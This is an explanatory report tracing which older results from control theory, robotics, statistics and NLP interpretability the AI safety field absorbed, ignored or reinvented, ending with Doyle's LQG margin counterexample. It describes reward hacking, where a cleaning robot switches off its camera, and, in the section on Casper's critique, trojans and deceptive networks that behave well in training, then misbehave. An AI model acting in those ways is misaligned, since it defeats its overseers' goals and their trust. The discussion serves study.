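# Alignment-relevant results from researchers who never used alignment vocabulary

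## The alignment problem, its vocabulary and the older fields beside it

The alignment problem is how to get an artificial intelligence (AI) system to pursue what its designers or users intend, rather than something that only resembles it. Researchers who describe their work as AI safety or AI alignment (here called the safety field) have used the word "alignment" for this problem since about 2014. Control engineers, roboticists, statisticians and people who prove software correct had encountered versions of it for decades before that, and many still work on it without using the word. Tracing how much of their work the safety field used, missed or rediscovered requires some shared terms.

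### A cleaning robot and the terms it needs

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) uses a fictional office cleaning robot as its running example. If the robot's designers reward it for seeing no messes, it can earn that reward by cleaning, but also by disabling its vision or covering a spill with something it can't see through.

Suppose the office has ten messes, the robot can clean one a minute, and at the end of each minute it loses a point for every mess it can still see. Over ten minutes, a robot that cleans loses 9 + 8 + … + 0 = 45 points. A robot that switches off its camera in the first minute and stands still loses nothing. If the penalty counted the messes actually on the floor, the cleaning robot would still lose 45 points, but the robot with its camera off would lose 100.

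Better learning doesn't help here. The robot would end up cleaning the office only if it weren't capable enough to discover the camera switch. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, made the general point in a 2015 essay for Edge, an online magazine, where he wrote that "being better at making decisions is not the same as making better decisions".

A policy $\pi$ is a rule by which a system chooses its action in each state $s$ of the world, such as "switch off the camera, then stand still". The points are a reward function $R$, the numerical score that a learning system's training maximises. After each action, the world moves to a new state. Reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) searches for the policy with the highest expected total reward, $J_R(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t R(s_t)\right]$. If $R^*$ is the reward function the designers would have written had they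 thought of everything, the blind robot has a high $J_R$ and a low $J_{R^*}$.

Engineers who had never heard of alignment used the same mathematics. A diagram in Ge's 2016 lecture slides, *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, has "reinforcement learning" and "optimal control" in one box, with "controller" and "policy" as names for its output. The distinction between policy and reward still matters. *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) points out that a slight change in the environment, such as more noise in how actions turn out, can make a learned policy useless, while the reward function carries over.

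A specification is any precise statement of what a system must do. It can be a reward function, a logical formula ("never enter the stairwell") or a test that the system has to pass. Specification gaming means satisfying the specification without achieving the intended outcome. Amodei and colleagues called this reward hacking when the specification is a reward.

In a feedback loop, a system's effects on the world come back to it as input. A thermostat heats a room, measures the temperature and adjusts. A recommender system, the software that picks the next video or post, learns from people's clicks, which depend partly on what it showed them earlier.

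Nobody can write a reward function by hand for qualities such as helpfulness. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers show people pairs of a model's outputs, record which one they prefer, fit a numerical reward to those choices and train the model to increase it. The fitted reward is only a proxy for what people wanted, so the trouble with the camera can recur. If training pushes the fitted reward high enough, the quality it stands for may fall, which researchers call reward over-optimisation.

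### Where the vocabulary came from

Worry about alignment is much older than the term. The mathematician Norbert Wiener founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (Wiener, 1960), he drew two warnings from learning programs that could beat their own programmers at checkers after 10 to 20 hours of playing and training.

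Wiener argued that human control of a machine is itself a feedback loop, and that the loop fails if information arrives late. An off switch is of little use to an operator who learns too late that he should press it. Wiener compared the operator to a patient with locomotor ataxia, whose muscles are sound but who can't stand up because he gets no signal of where his limbs are.

Wiener also warned that a machine may pursue its purpose too literally. A bottle factory programmed for maximum productivity might make so many unsaleable bottles that its owner goes bankrupt before he learns he should have stopped production six months earlier. His military example is closer to modern practice. Nobody can train a machine on a large enough sample of real nuclear wars, so its builders would have to train it on a war game. If the rules for winning the game differ from what the country wants, the machine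 may win on points at the cost of national survival. Wiener therefore advised making certain beforehand that "the purpose put into the machine" is the one its owners actually want, but he offered no method for doing so.

Four decades later the subject acquired an organisation and a name. Eliezer Yudkowsky founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence in 2000, and it became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2012, according to *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline* (Burden et al., 2023). In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (2001), Yudkowsky called a benevolent AI "Friendly" and described the design features that would produce one. He was writing about machines at or above the human level, which did not exist.

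"Value alignment" appeared almost immediately in a quite different setting. Shapiro and Schachter (2002), in *User-agent value alignment*, started from the principal-agent problem in economics, which is how to get a delegate with different values to serve the aims of the person delegating. In their version, the user is the principal, a piece of software is the agent, and the two perceive the world in different terms. They proved that one can always create the conditions necessary for trust between user and agent. The paper drew little attention; *Who else prefers "AI alignment" to "AI safety"?*, a forum post on the history of the term, counted 18 citations of it and left open whether Russell had taken the phrase from there when he used it in 2014.

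The term caught on that year. In the discussion thread *When was the term "AI alignment" coined?*, a participant from MIRI reports that drafts of the institute's research agenda used "Friendly AI" on 23 October and "aligned AI" by 20 November. The same participant recalls that Russell suggested the word, but another participant asked Russell in person, and Russell said he had not coined it. MIRI dropped "value" from the phrase so that people would not mistake learning human values for the whole problem. The noun phrase "AI alignment" dates from about 2016. By 2020 it was the title of a section in a Wikipedia article and close to the title of a popular book, Brian Christian's *The Alignment Problem*.

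*Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, also from 2016, did much to bring the subject into ordinary machine learning. Amodei and colleagues at Google Brain, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley wrote about accidents rather than superintelligence, and listed five problems. Two arise when designers specify the wrong objective: negative side effects (a robot knocks over a vase because that is quicker) and reward hacking. A third, scalable oversight, is the difficulty of supervising a system when checking its work takes a lot of time or money. The other two arise during learning. Safe exploration means trying new actions without causing harm, such as by putting a wet mop in an electrical outlet, and robustness to distributional shift means behaving well in conditions that differ from those in training.

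They described a sizable body of earlier work on exploration and distributional shift, and cited work from neighbouring fields. For reward hacking and side effects, though, they judged that "less prior work exists". This judgement is the most open to challenge, because people in formal verification and robotics had long dealt, under other names, with systems that meet only the letter of a requirement.

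### What people mean by "alignment" in 2026

The word has since spread well beyond its first users, and its meaning has loosened. *Position* (Jha, Svarc and Bagiński, 2026), a paper for a leading machine-learning conference, distinguishes three aims that the word is used for.

| Aim | What researchers try to align | With what |
|---|---|---|
| Task reliability | behaviour that they can measure locally | the developer's intentions |
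| Social judiciousness | deployed systems in their social setting | some outside moral or social standard |
| Takeover avoidance | what a future, very capable system optimises for | goals that do not lead it to seize control |

These aims can conflict. A recommender that maximises clicks exactly as its developers wished succeeds at task reliability but fails at social judiciousness if it leaves its users addicted or polarised. Training a language model to make fewer factual errors helps with both aims, but someone worried about takeover may object that it also makes a possibly misaligned system more competent. Jha and colleagues conclude that the disagreement is partly about facts, chiefly how plausible a takeover is, and that a better definition can't settle it.

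Even a single alignment aim can be defined in several ways. Hu's lecture for Stanford's reinforcement learning course, *Value Alignment* (2026), distinguished doing what users intend, what they prefer and what is in their best interest, and added doing what is morally right to account for everyone else. *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (LaCroix, 2026) treats alignment as a governance problem, in which one should ask whether a system is aligned enough, for whom, and what is given up to achieve this. Like Shapiro and Schachter, LaCroix builds on the principal-agent framework.

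The definition at the head of this section, pursuing what designers or users intend, is closest to task reliability but narrower in one respect. Task reliability counts any shortfall from the best possible output as misalignment, so a robot that aims at the bin and misses is misaligned. Under the narrower definition, that robot is only incompetent. The definition suits a comparison with older fields because an engineer can also ask whether an autopilot does what its designers or users intend. Its drawback is that it gives little weight to systems that might deceive their supervisors, a problem that is central to takeover avoidance and that autopilot designers never had to consider.

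### The source fields

Control theorists study feedback loops, which steer a physical system, such as an aircraft or a chemical plant, using measurements of what it is doing. They also study how wrong their equations can be before the steering fails. A controller that is optimal according to those equations may leave very little room for error.

Researchers in robust reinforcement learning have the same worry about learned policies, and ask how to choose one when the model of the world used in planning may be wrong. A common approach is to fix an uncertainty set $\mathcal{U}$ of models that might be true and choose the policy with the best worst-case result over that set: $\max_\pi \min_{P \in \mathcal{U}} J(\pi, P)$.

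For roboticists, specification is the practical question of how to tell a machine precisely what to do, and which unwanted behaviours would also satisfy the instruction. For example, a robot that never goes where people are obeys the rule "if a person comes near, slow down", which is called vacuous satisfaction because the rule's condition is never met.

Formal verification means proving mathematically that a program, circuit or machine, as modelled, meets its specification. People in this field ask what they can prove about every possible run of a system, including runs that no test would reach. They also have to ask whether the model resembles the real system and whether the specification expresses what its author meant, since the proof covers neither.

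Statisticians and weather forecasters study calibration, which is how closely stated confidence matches the frequency of being right. If a forecaster is well calibrated, it rains on about 70 per cent of the days she gives a 70 per cent chance of rain. They also worked out how to score forecasts so that a forecaster does best, on average, by reporting the probability she really believes.

Auditors of recommender systems study how a deployed system affects its users, working from outside the company and without access to the code. Russell (2019), in *Human Compatible*, argued that an algorithm that maximises clicks learns to change its users, because people with more extreme views are easier to predict. It is up to auditors to find out whether real platforms create this feedback loop.

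Russell's Edge essay gives a reason not to expect much from any of these fields. He wrote that AI had followed operations research, statistics and economics in taking the utility function (the objective) as given from outside and treating any error in it as someone else's fault. This seems right about much of control theory and robust reinforcement learning, where the usual concern is a wrong model of the world and the objective isn't questioned. It fits specification and verification less well, since people in those fields regularly check whether a requirement is the one they wanted.

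AI safety research shares vocabulary with older engineering fields. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025), in *AI Safety for Everyone*, reviewed 383 papers, most of them peer-reviewed, and mapped which terms occur together in titles and abstracts. They found four clusters, including one on safe reinforcement learning that mirrors control theory and one on supervised learning that mirrors reliability engineering. They read this as evidence that AI safety extends older safety engineering. But their database search looked for words beginning "safe", "robust" or "align", which would bring in control and statistics papers whether or not anyone in the safety field had read them. It also left out the online forums where much of the field's discussion takes place. Similar vocabulary shows that two groups had similar problems, but not that one learned from the other.

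### Which results count as coming from outside

This report counts a result as coming from outside the safety field if its first publication did not present it as alignment or as safety from advanced AI. Papers on ordinary engineering safety can still qualify. "Lyapunov Design for Safe Reinforcement Learning Control", from AAAI's 2002 symposium *Safe Learning Agents*, qualifies because keeping a learning controller stable is a normal engineering aim. Shapiro and Schachter's "User-agent value alignment", from the same symposium, does not qualify, even though it was obscure, because it was presented as alignment.

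The rule applies to publications rather than people, which matters most for Russell. He was already thinking about the long-term question in 1995, when he ended his textbook with a section called "What If We Do Succeed?" His three-page *Learning Agents for Uncertain Environments (Extended Abstract)* (1998) introduced inverse reinforcement learning, the problem of working out from behaviour which reward function someone is pursuing, and suggested it as a way to model human and animal behaviour. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, the fuller treatment he wrote with Andrew Ng in 2000, proposed using it to learn skills from an expert and to find out what a natural system optimises. Neither use has anything to do with dangerous AI, so inverse reinforcement learning counts as an outside result.

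Russell's later extension of inverse reinforcement learning belonged to the safety field from its first publication. By his own account, he became convinced in 2013 that superhuman AI might be the most important question facing humanity. He told Quanta Magazine (*Artificial Intelligence Will Do What We Ask. That's a Problem*, 2020) that he connected the method with this worry while talking to the philosopher Nick Bostrom at a meeting in the German foreign ministry. A grant summary published by the Future of Life Institute, which funds work on risks from advanced technology, then proposed a "cooperative, game-theoretic extension" of the method as a route to value alignment. Jha and colleagues list Ng, by contrast, among the researchers who dismissed AI takeover as science fiction.

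Wiener's 1960 essay counts as safety work because he wrote it as a warning about machines that outpace their makers, while his earlier mathematics of prediction and filtering counts as control theory. The work of some younger roboticists also has to be classified paper by paper. Dorsa Sadigh at Stanford and Scott Niekum at the University of Texas both appear in the Quanta article as alignment researchers. They study how robots learn what people want, which is a robotics problem whether or not it is called alignment.

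## What it means for a result to be absorbed, ignored or reinvented

Safety researchers can absorb, reinvent or ignore a result from outside their field. They have absorbed it if it entered their work by a traceable route, whether or not they still cite it. They have reinvented it if they reached it independently under another name. They have ignored it if it was available and relevant but they neither used it nor reached it themselves. Each label applies to a single result rather than a whole field, because a researcher may know a field well and still miss a relevant theorem.

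### Four tests

This report decides which result came first by comparing the dates of their first public versions. A forum post counts as publication, because a lot of safety work appears nowhere else. Results published within about a year of each other count as simultaneous and get no verdict. Whitty (2014), in *Some Comments on Multiple Discovery in Mathematics*, distinguishes simultaneous discovery from its "close cousin", repeated discovery, and only repeated discovery can be reinvention.

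The next question is how the earlier result reached the later work, if it did. If the later work cites the earlier, the answer is usually simple. If it doesn't, one has to ask whether its authors could have known about the result, for instance from a textbook, a shared co-author or a conference they attended. Even if they could have, that doesn't prove they did.

One also has to check whether the two results are the same. Two mathematical results are the same if each follows from the other once both are written in one notation. For example, a control engineer who minimises an expected cost $C$ and a machine-learning researcher who maximises an expected reward $R$ are solving the same problem if $C = -R$. Two empirical claims are the same if evidence against one would count equally against the other, and two methods are the same if they give the same output from the same input. Many pairs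 that look alike fail these tests because one is a special case of the other, or because they have only a question in common.

The last question is what the later work added, such as a more general proof, an algorithm that needs less compute or an experiment on a larger system. Work that adds something can still be a reinvention, but it does more than repeat the earlier result.

| Verdict | Evidence needed | Evidence that would overturn it |
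|---|---|---|
| Absorbed | an earlier outside result and a route from it into safety work | signs that safety researchers got there on their own |
| Reinvented | an earlier outside result, the same result in later safety work, and no route between them | a citation, shared author or textbook that links the two |
| Ignored | an earlier outside result that would have changed some piece of safety work, and no use of it there | a safety paper that uses it or derives it again |

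A verdict can include dates, because a result's status can change. If safety researchers overlooked a theorem for twenty years and took it up in 2023, it was ignored until 2023 and has been absorbed since.

### Repeated discoveries, lost citations and unread literatures

Reinvention is common in science. In *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science* (1963), the sociologist Robert Merton used the word "multiples" for similar discoveries that scientists make independently, whether at the same time or years apart. Two other sociologists had listed about 150 of them in 1922, and Merton noted that scholars had been rediscovering the idea of multiples itself for centuries. In 1961 he had gone further, hypothesizing that "all scientific discoveries are in principle multiples" (quoted in *Classics in Historiography of Science*). On that view, discoveries made only once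 are the ones that need explaining.

Critics whose objections appear in *Multiple Discovery* (2026) reply that some discoveries fit this scheme much better than others. Large-scale evidence tends to support Merton, but it depends on a loose definition of sameness. In *Is Science Inevitable?*, Li, Lin and Wu (2025) searched more than 40 million journal articles for papers that had independently displaced the same older reference, and concluded that breakthroughs typically arise as multiples. Later authors can use two papers for the same purpose even when the papers make different claims, so this method can't replace comparing the claims themselves.

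If Merton was even roughly right, reinvention alone doesn't prove carelessness. It matters whether the second discoverer could have found the first result. Later scientists repeated many of Henry Cavendish's discoveries because they had no access to his work, but anyone writing about neural networks in 2020 could search for a paper from 2012.

A missing citation proves little about whether a result was absorbed, ignored or reinvented. Hardly anyone who fits a line by least squares cites Adrien-Marie Legendre, who published the method in 1805. In a 1988 article on credit in science, Merton used the term "obliteration by incorporation" for cases where an idea becomes so much a part of standard knowledge that its source disappears. According to Calhoun (2010), in *Robert K. Merton*, sociologists took up Merton's own contributions and stopped attributing them. Merton thought that many such omissions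 were only apparent, because informed colleagues recognise the source anyway. One test is therefore whether readers can still trace the source. They can find the original literature from the term "least squares", but a new name for an old method gives them no such lead, so renaming is better evidence of reinvention than a missing citation is.

"Ignored" is the hardest label to justify, because researchers in every field leave most of science unread. Justifying it requires saying what people would have concluded if they had read the work they missed. Don Swanson, an information scientist at the University of Chicago, found a way to do this in medicine. In *Undiscovered Public Knowledge*, Swanson and Smalheiser (1996) looked for two sets of articles, one connecting A with B and the other connecting B with C, so that anyone who read both could infer that A might affect C. They then checked the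 citations. If neither set cited the other, and other articles seldom or never cited the two together, perhaps nobody had drawn the inference.

Swanson's first case, from 1986, was fish oil. One literature reported that an acid in fish oil makes blood less viscous. Another reported abnormally viscous blood in patients with Raynaud's disease, in which cold sets off spasms in small blood vessels. Nobody had suggested in print that the oil might help these patients. Two years later Swanson could cite a controlled trial with 32 patients, in which the researchers concluded that fish oil may improve tolerance of cold and delay the spasms. By 1996 he and Smalheiser had seven examples. They had picked these themselves, so the examples show that such gaps exist but not how common they are.

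In two of the seven cases, the two literatures were already in contact. In one of these, researchers had already studied whether the anti-inflammatory drug indomethacin protects against Alzheimer's disease, but none had noted in print that it might also worsen patients' thinking. Contact between two fields therefore doesn't guarantee that a particular result will pass from one to the other. The missed result may also be a warning. *The Creation of New Knowledge by Information Retrieval and Classification* (1989) lists a hidden refutation or qualification of a hypothesis among the forms of undiscovered public knowledge.

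### Casper's charge against interpretability researchers

People have long complained about old ideas being given new names, and those who complain usually have a stake in who gets credit. Merton collected many of these complaints. In 1906 the American sociologist Lester Ward complained that a rival's big book contained only what he and a friend had been writing for years, in different words. Gaetano Mosca accused Vilfredo Pareto of taking his theory of the "political class" and changing the name to the more popular "elite".

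In 2023 Stephen Casper, a computer scientist at MIT, made a similar complaint about his own area, interpretability, which is the study of what goes on inside a neural network. He argued that interpretability researchers in the safety field had reinvented, reframed or renamed several existing lines of work. The tests give very different results for three of his examples.

The best-known example concerns how a network stores concepts. Each layer of a network turns its input into a list of numbers called activations, one for each artificial neuron. A neuron often responds to several unrelated features instead of a single one, such as "cat". Casper traced the study of this problem in deep learning to Yoshua Bengio and colleagues, who called it "entanglement" in 2012. In 2016, Sanjeev Arora and colleagues wrote about "polysemous" words, which have several meanings, and described the vectors that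 represent them as being in "superposition". Chris Olah and colleagues, working in the safety field, described neurons with several unrelated features in 2017. In 2020 they named such neurons "polysemantic" and also used the term "superposition". By then, Casper wrote, "entanglement" was the standard term, and the 2020 article mentioned it without a citation.

So the older field has the earlier dates. Whether the ideas are the same takes a little algebra. Suppose that feature $i$ is present with strength $x_i$ and that the network represents it by a direction $w_i$, a vector of length one, so that the activations are

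$$h = \sum_{i=1}^{m} x_i w_i .$$

If two neurons represent two features along the directions $w_1 = (1,1)/\sqrt{2}$ and $w_2 = (1,-1)/\sqrt{2}$, both neurons respond to both features, so the representation is entangled and the neurons are polysemantic. The directions are perpendicular, though, so no information is lost, and the dot product of $h$ with $w_1$ is exactly $x_1$.

Superposition means representing more features than there are neurons. For example, two neurons can represent three features whose directions are 120 degrees apart. If only feature 1 is present, at strength 1, the dot products of the neurons' activation vector $h$ with the three directions are 1, −½ and −½, and setting negative values to zero leaves the right answer. If features 1 and 2 are both present at strength 1, the dot products are ½, ½ and −1, and each feature appears at half its true strength, so the arrangement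 works well only if features rarely occur together.

"Polysemantic" is thus close to a new word for "entangled", but superposition is the narrower claim that a shortage of neurons is one cause of entanglement. Casper's better precedents for superposition are Arora's paper, which treats the vector for an ambiguous word as a weighted sum of vectors for its meanings, and Simon Thorpe's 1989 work on "distributed coding", which showed how a system can represent more concepts than it has dimensions. The safety field also added to this work in 2022, when researchers at Anthropic trained small networks on artificial features and found that the networks used superposition when the features were rare.

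Casper believed that Olah and colleagues had known of the entanglement literature, which would rule out reinvention. On that account, they absorbed the idea under a new name and credited it poorly until 2022, when Casper found their discussion of earlier work much more thorough. The published evidence doesn't show whether they absorbed or reinvented superposition, because using the same word as earlier work doesn't prove that they got the idea from it. Casper also said that safety researchers had largely passed over the older field's methods for training networks to be less entangled. If he was right, those methods had been ignored as of 2023.

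His second example was a method for finding out whether a network internally treats a statement as true. It uses a probe, a small classifier that researchers train on a network's activations to see whether they contain some piece of information. Collin Burns and colleagues published the method in 2022 as "contrast-consistent search". They turned each yes-or-no question into two statements, one for each answer, and trained a probe to assign them probabilities of being true, $p^+$ and $p^-$, that minimise

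$$\left(p^+ - (1 - p^-)\right)^2 + \min(p^+, p^-)^2 .$$

The first term pushes the two probabilities to add up to one. The second keeps the probe from outputting ½ every time, because probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 give a total loss of 0.01, while ½ and ½ give 0.25. Training uses no labels showing which statement is true.

Casper thought the method promising and called his objections nitpicks. He would have named it "contrastive probing" and called it "self-supervised" rather than "unsupervised", because it needs pairs in which one statement is true and the other false. He also complained that the paper did not engage with the probing literature, where others had already trained probes without labels. This is not reinvention, because Casper did not say that anyone had used the same objective before. Burns and colleagues absorbed the probe, kept its name, and added a new way to train it.

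The third pair was trojans and deception. A trojan is a hidden behaviour that an attacker plants by tampering with the training data. For example, a network might read road signs correctly unless a sign has a yellow sticker on it. The deception that safety researchers worry about is a network behaving well during training and testing while pursuing some other goal, then misbehaving once it has the opportunity. Casper considered detecting and fixing the two to be almost identical technical problems, differing mainly in that an attacker plants a trojan whereas deception emerges from training.

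One reader of Casper's post thought the connection between trojans and deception was a big stretch. Trojan detectors look for behaviour that changes sharply on some cue. Whether a system is deceptive depends more on how it reasons, and a deceptive system may not behave very differently from an honest one. The reader is right that the two problems only partly overlap. A good trojan detector might catch a network that deceives only on a cue, but it could miss one that always slants its answers slightly. The verdict is still "absorbed" because Casper wrote that many safety researchers understood the connection and were doing excellent work with trojans.

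### Whether reframing is valuable

Some readers of Casper's post disagreed that renaming and reinventing are faults. One voted strongly against it, mainly because they thought reframing has value in itself. Another argued that groups within one research community often work on the same topic in different terms, which is a problem only if a group is cut off and the isolation wastes effort. This critic thought Casper's evidence was about as consistent with normal, harmless overlap. They wanted him to name a paper that claimed as new something another paper already contained, because researchers often work on the same topic but do the same technical work much less often than people think. It is also hard to trace who influenced whom from publications alone, because so much communication is private.

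Casper answered that isolation is usually harmful, and that the different terminology had confused and limited him. He said his main concern was that Olah and colleagues had started a line of research that caused confusion and redundant work, rather than that citations were missing.

The critic is right to ask for matching papers, and by that standard much of Casper's charge of reinvention is weak. It is weakest where he argued that explaining a network's mechanism is much like program synthesis, the automatic writing of programs to fit a description. A reader objected that the two were far too loosely alike for this to count as reinvention. When the critic added that safety researchers had long compared their work to reverse engineering, Casper said they had drawn the analogy without taking up the methods. If so, they neglected a useful literature, which is a different complaint from renaming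 it.

Merton defended duplication better than Casper's critics did. He was arguing against research funders who wanted to eliminate it. He pointed out that several independent attempts at a hard problem make it more likely that someone succeeds. A second discovery also improves the odds that an idea catches on, because published findings often go unnoticed until someone makes them again. Independent agreement is also evidence that a result is correct, although people sometimes make the same mistake independently. Merton allowed that duplication may be wasteful for routine problems.

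None of these benefits comes from the new name. If two groups reach the same result but name it differently, readers may not notice that each confirms the other. A new name can attract people to a neglected idea, but it can still do so if its users also mention the old one.

### A second account of the same dispute

*Mechanistic?* (Saphra and Wiegreffe, 2024) tells the history from the side of natural language processing (NLP), the field that builds and studies software for human language. Saphra and Wiegreffe both belong to NLP's older interpretability community, so they too have a stake, and their evidence for their colleagues' frustration is mostly social media posts. But they date individual methods, so we can partly check Casper's account against theirs.

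Olah coined "mechanistic interpretability" in 2020, when most interpretability research concerned images and consisted of highlighting the pixels that had influenced a network's answer. Tracing a network's internal workings was a real departure from that research. But when his group turned to language models in 2021, NLP researchers had been studying the internals of such models since at least 2016.

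Saphra and Wiegreffe give Casper little support on entanglement. They credit the observation that one neuron can respond to unrelated concepts to Olah's 2020 article and a paper from the same year by Jesse Mu and Jacob Andreas, and do not trace it to the literature of 2012. Their history suggests that Casper could have argued more forcefully about probing. NLP researchers had discovered that badly designed probes could seem to extract more information from random vectors than from a trained network's vectors. They responded with better baselines and with experiments that alter the activations to see whether the output changes. Saphra and Wiegreffe write that recent probes from safety researchers inherit many of the old criticisms, including the lack of causal evidence. Safety researchers had adopted probes more readily than the warnings about them, which is the more damaging form of Swanson's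 problem.

Activation patching also shows how a citation can mislead. Researchers using this technique copy activations from one run of a network into another to find out which of them change the answer. A popular 2022 guide by Neel Nanda, a leading safety researcher, credited the technique to a paper from that year, but two other groups had applied it to neural networks in 2020. The earlier work counts as "absorbed", though it reached safety researchers through a later paper that got the credit.

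The newcomers also made their own discoveries. NLP researchers had described what individual attention heads do (the parts of a language model that control which earlier words it draws on). Olah's group explained how pairs of heads work together to continue a repeated pattern, such as predicting B after "ABABA". According to Saphra and Wiegreffe, this excited the NLP community, which had not worked this out.

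The ignorance was mutual. Until mid-2023 most mechanistic interpretability research appeared on blogs, forums and chat servers, and many NLP researchers didn't know it existed. Mechanistic interpretability researchers then began to publish at academic conferences, and established NLP researchers began to speak at their meetings. The older interpretability work, or at least its better-known methods, therefore can't accurately be described as ignored after about 2023. As of 2024, mechanistic interpretability researchers still seldom submitted to the specialist NLP venues where people had been working on the same questions.

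## Control theory: optimal controllers with no safety margin

In 1978, John Doyle proved that a controller can be optimal for its objective and still fail if the equations used to design it are a few per cent wrong. His example is small enough to check by hand. The result bears directly on AI safety because Perrier (2025), in *Out of Control*, used the same design method to illustrate the case for a control theory of alignment.

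### Feedback and its margins

A feedback controller measures a system and pushes back. Suppose $x$ is how far a chemical reactor is above its proper temperature. Left alone, this excess grows at a rate equal to its own size, because hot reactions release heat faster. The controller applies a correction $u$ in proportion to the excess:

$$\dot x = x + m u, \qquad u = -kx, \qquad\text{so}\qquad \dot x = (1 - mk)\,x .$$

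Here $\dot x$ is the rate of change of $x$, and the gain $m$ is the real effect of a correction divided by the effect the designer expected. The loop is stable, meaning that disturbances die away, if $mk > 1$. The range of $m$ that keeps the loop stable is its gain margin. With $k = 2$, that range is every $m$ above ½, so the loop is stable even if the cooling is just over half as strong as expected, or many times stronger.

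Delay can also destabilise a loop, because a late correction responds to an excess that has since changed. Engineers measure lag in degrees of a cycle, and a loop's phase margin is the largest extra lag it can tolerate without becoming unstable. With $k = 2$ the phase margin is 60 degrees. If the excess grows at a rate of one per minute, that is a delay of about 36 seconds.

A linear-quadratic regulator (LQR) is a controller that minimises a total cost, in this case $\int (q x^2 + u^2)\,dt$. The weight $q$ sets how much a temperature error matters compared with control effort. For the reactor, the optimal gain is $k = 1 + \sqrt{1+q}$, which is always above 2, so the optimal controller has at least the margins just described.

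This is true of every LQR that measures the whole state, the set of numbers that, together with future inputs, determines what a system will do. Safonov and Fan (1997), in *Special Issue on Multivariable Stability Margin*, credit the gain margin to a 1975 master's thesis by P. K. Wong at MIT. Wong proved that each control channel tolerates a 50 per cent loss of gain or an unlimited increase, even if all the channels vary at once. Safonov and Michael Athans added the 60-degree phase margin in 1976.

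Let $L(\omega)$ be the complex number by which the loop multiplies a sine wave of frequency $\omega$ on one trip round. If the gain is multiplied by $m$, the loop is on the edge of instability when $mL(\omega) = -1$, or $L(\omega) = -1/m$, at some frequency. For an LQR with one control channel, $|1 + L(\omega)| \ge 1$ at every frequency, so $L(\omega)$ is always at least 1 away from −1. For any $m$ above ½, $-1/m$ is less than 1 away from −1, so $L(\omega)$ can never equal it.

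### Doyle's counterexample

Sensors usually measure only part of the state, and with noise. The standard remedy was a Kalman filter, which runs a simulation alongside the real system and corrects the simulation whenever its predicted measurement differs from the real one. Putting the filter's estimates into the LQR formula gives a linear-quadratic-Gaussian (LQG) controller. If the model is right and the noise is Gaussian, no other controller has a lower expected cost.

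Nobody had settled whether LQG controllers had guaranteed margins too. Doyle (1978), in *Guaranteed margins for LQG regulators*, answered in an abstract that reads, in full, "There are none." The proof is a system with two state variables, of which the sensor reads only the first:

$$\dot x_1 = x_1 + x_2 + w, \qquad \dot x_2 = x_2 + m u + w, \qquad y = x_1 + v .$$

The noises $w$ and $v$ have intensities $\sigma$ and 1, and the running cost is $q(x_1+x_2)^2 + u^2$. The optimal controller applies $u = -f(\hat x_1 + \hat x_2)$, where the hats mark estimates and $f = 2 + \sqrt{4+q}$. The filter adds $d\,(y - \hat x_1)$ to the rate of change of both estimates, where $d = 2 + \sqrt{4+\sigma}$. The filter's simulation sets the gain $m$ to 1, whatever the real gain is.

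To test stability, one combines the two equations for the system with the two for the filter and computes their characteristic polynomial, whose roots are the growth rates of disturbances:

$$s^4 + (d+f-4)s^3 + (df-2d-2f+6)s^2 + \big(d+f-4+2(m-1)df\big)s + 1-(m-1)df .$$

Doyle printed only the last two coefficients of the polynomial, which depend on $m$. Multiplying out the determinant confirms both. At $m = 1$ the polynomial factors, as expected, into $(s^2+(f-2)s+1)(s^2+(d-2)s+1)$, with one stable factor for the regulator and one for the filter.

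A stable loop needs every coefficient to be positive, and the last one is positive only if

$$m < 1 + \frac{1}{df} .$$

At $q = \sigma = 1$, $f$ and $d$ are both $2+\sqrt5 \approx 4.24$, so $df \approx 17.9$ and the upper limit is 1.056. An actuator 6 per cent stronger than expected therefore makes the optimal controller unstable. Stability requires positive coefficients, but they don't guarantee it. The full test (the Routh–Hurwitz criterion) puts the lower limit at 0.921, so an actuator 8 per cent weaker than expected also makes the controller unstable.

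| $q = \sigma$ | $f = d$ | Lowest safe gain, whole state measured (no upper limit) | Upper gain limit, state estimated |
|---|---|---|---|
| close to 0 | 4.00 | 0.50 | 1.0625 |
| 1 | 4.24 | 0.47 | 1.056 |
| 100 | 12.2 | 0.16 | 1.007 |
| 10,000 | 102 | 0.02 | 1.0001 |

Demanding more accuracy (a larger $q$) widens the safety margin of the controller with full measurement and narrows that of the controller with estimates. Doyle remarked that engineers had often treated a low weight on control effort and a high assumed noise level as rough ways to make designs less sensitive, but in this example they make the design more sensitive.

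Doyle suggested designing the filter for fictitious noise. Suppose $q = 1$ and the designer pretends that noise of intensity one million enters only where the control does. The loop then tolerates gains from 0.52 to 6. But the controller now reacts so strongly to sensor noise that, with the real noise at intensity 1, its expected cost is several hundred times higher. The quadratic cost has no term for an inaccurate model, so a designer can't decide by minimising it whether the margin justifies that increase.

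### How control engineers responded

Doyle's note explained failures that engineers had already seen. Safonov and Fan report that in one classified study, an LQG controller made a simulated Trident submarine surface unexpectedly in moderately rough seas. A study of the F-8C Crusader aircraft recommended common-sense changes to designs based on "pure" theory.

Part of the solution was to recover knowledge the field had lost. Margins had been central to the older theory of single feedback loops, but by 1975 most doctoral students in control no longer studied that theory. Rosenbrock and McMorran had complained in 1971 that LQG theory left out the essential requirement of an adequate stability margin. Few control theorists listened, even though the criticism came from their own field and used their own vocabulary.

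In robust control, which was new, the designer states how wrong the model may be before choosing a controller. Let $T = L/(1+L)$. Suppose the real system's response may differ from the model's by a fraction of up to $\varepsilon$ at each frequency, and the error adds no instability of its own. The loop is then stable for all such errors as long as $|T|$ stays below $1/\varepsilon$. The peak of $|T|$ over all frequencies is its H-infinity norm, and H-infinity control minimises peaks of this kind. In Doyle's example $|T|$ equals $df$ at zero frequency, so an engineer who plotted $|T|$ would have seen the 6 per cent limit at once.

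George Zames brought H-infinity into control theory in 1981. Mageirou and Ho had already developed an optimal theory of this type from game theory in 1977, and Safonov and Fan report that others independently rediscovered it ten years later. By the tests used here, this is reinvention within a single field.

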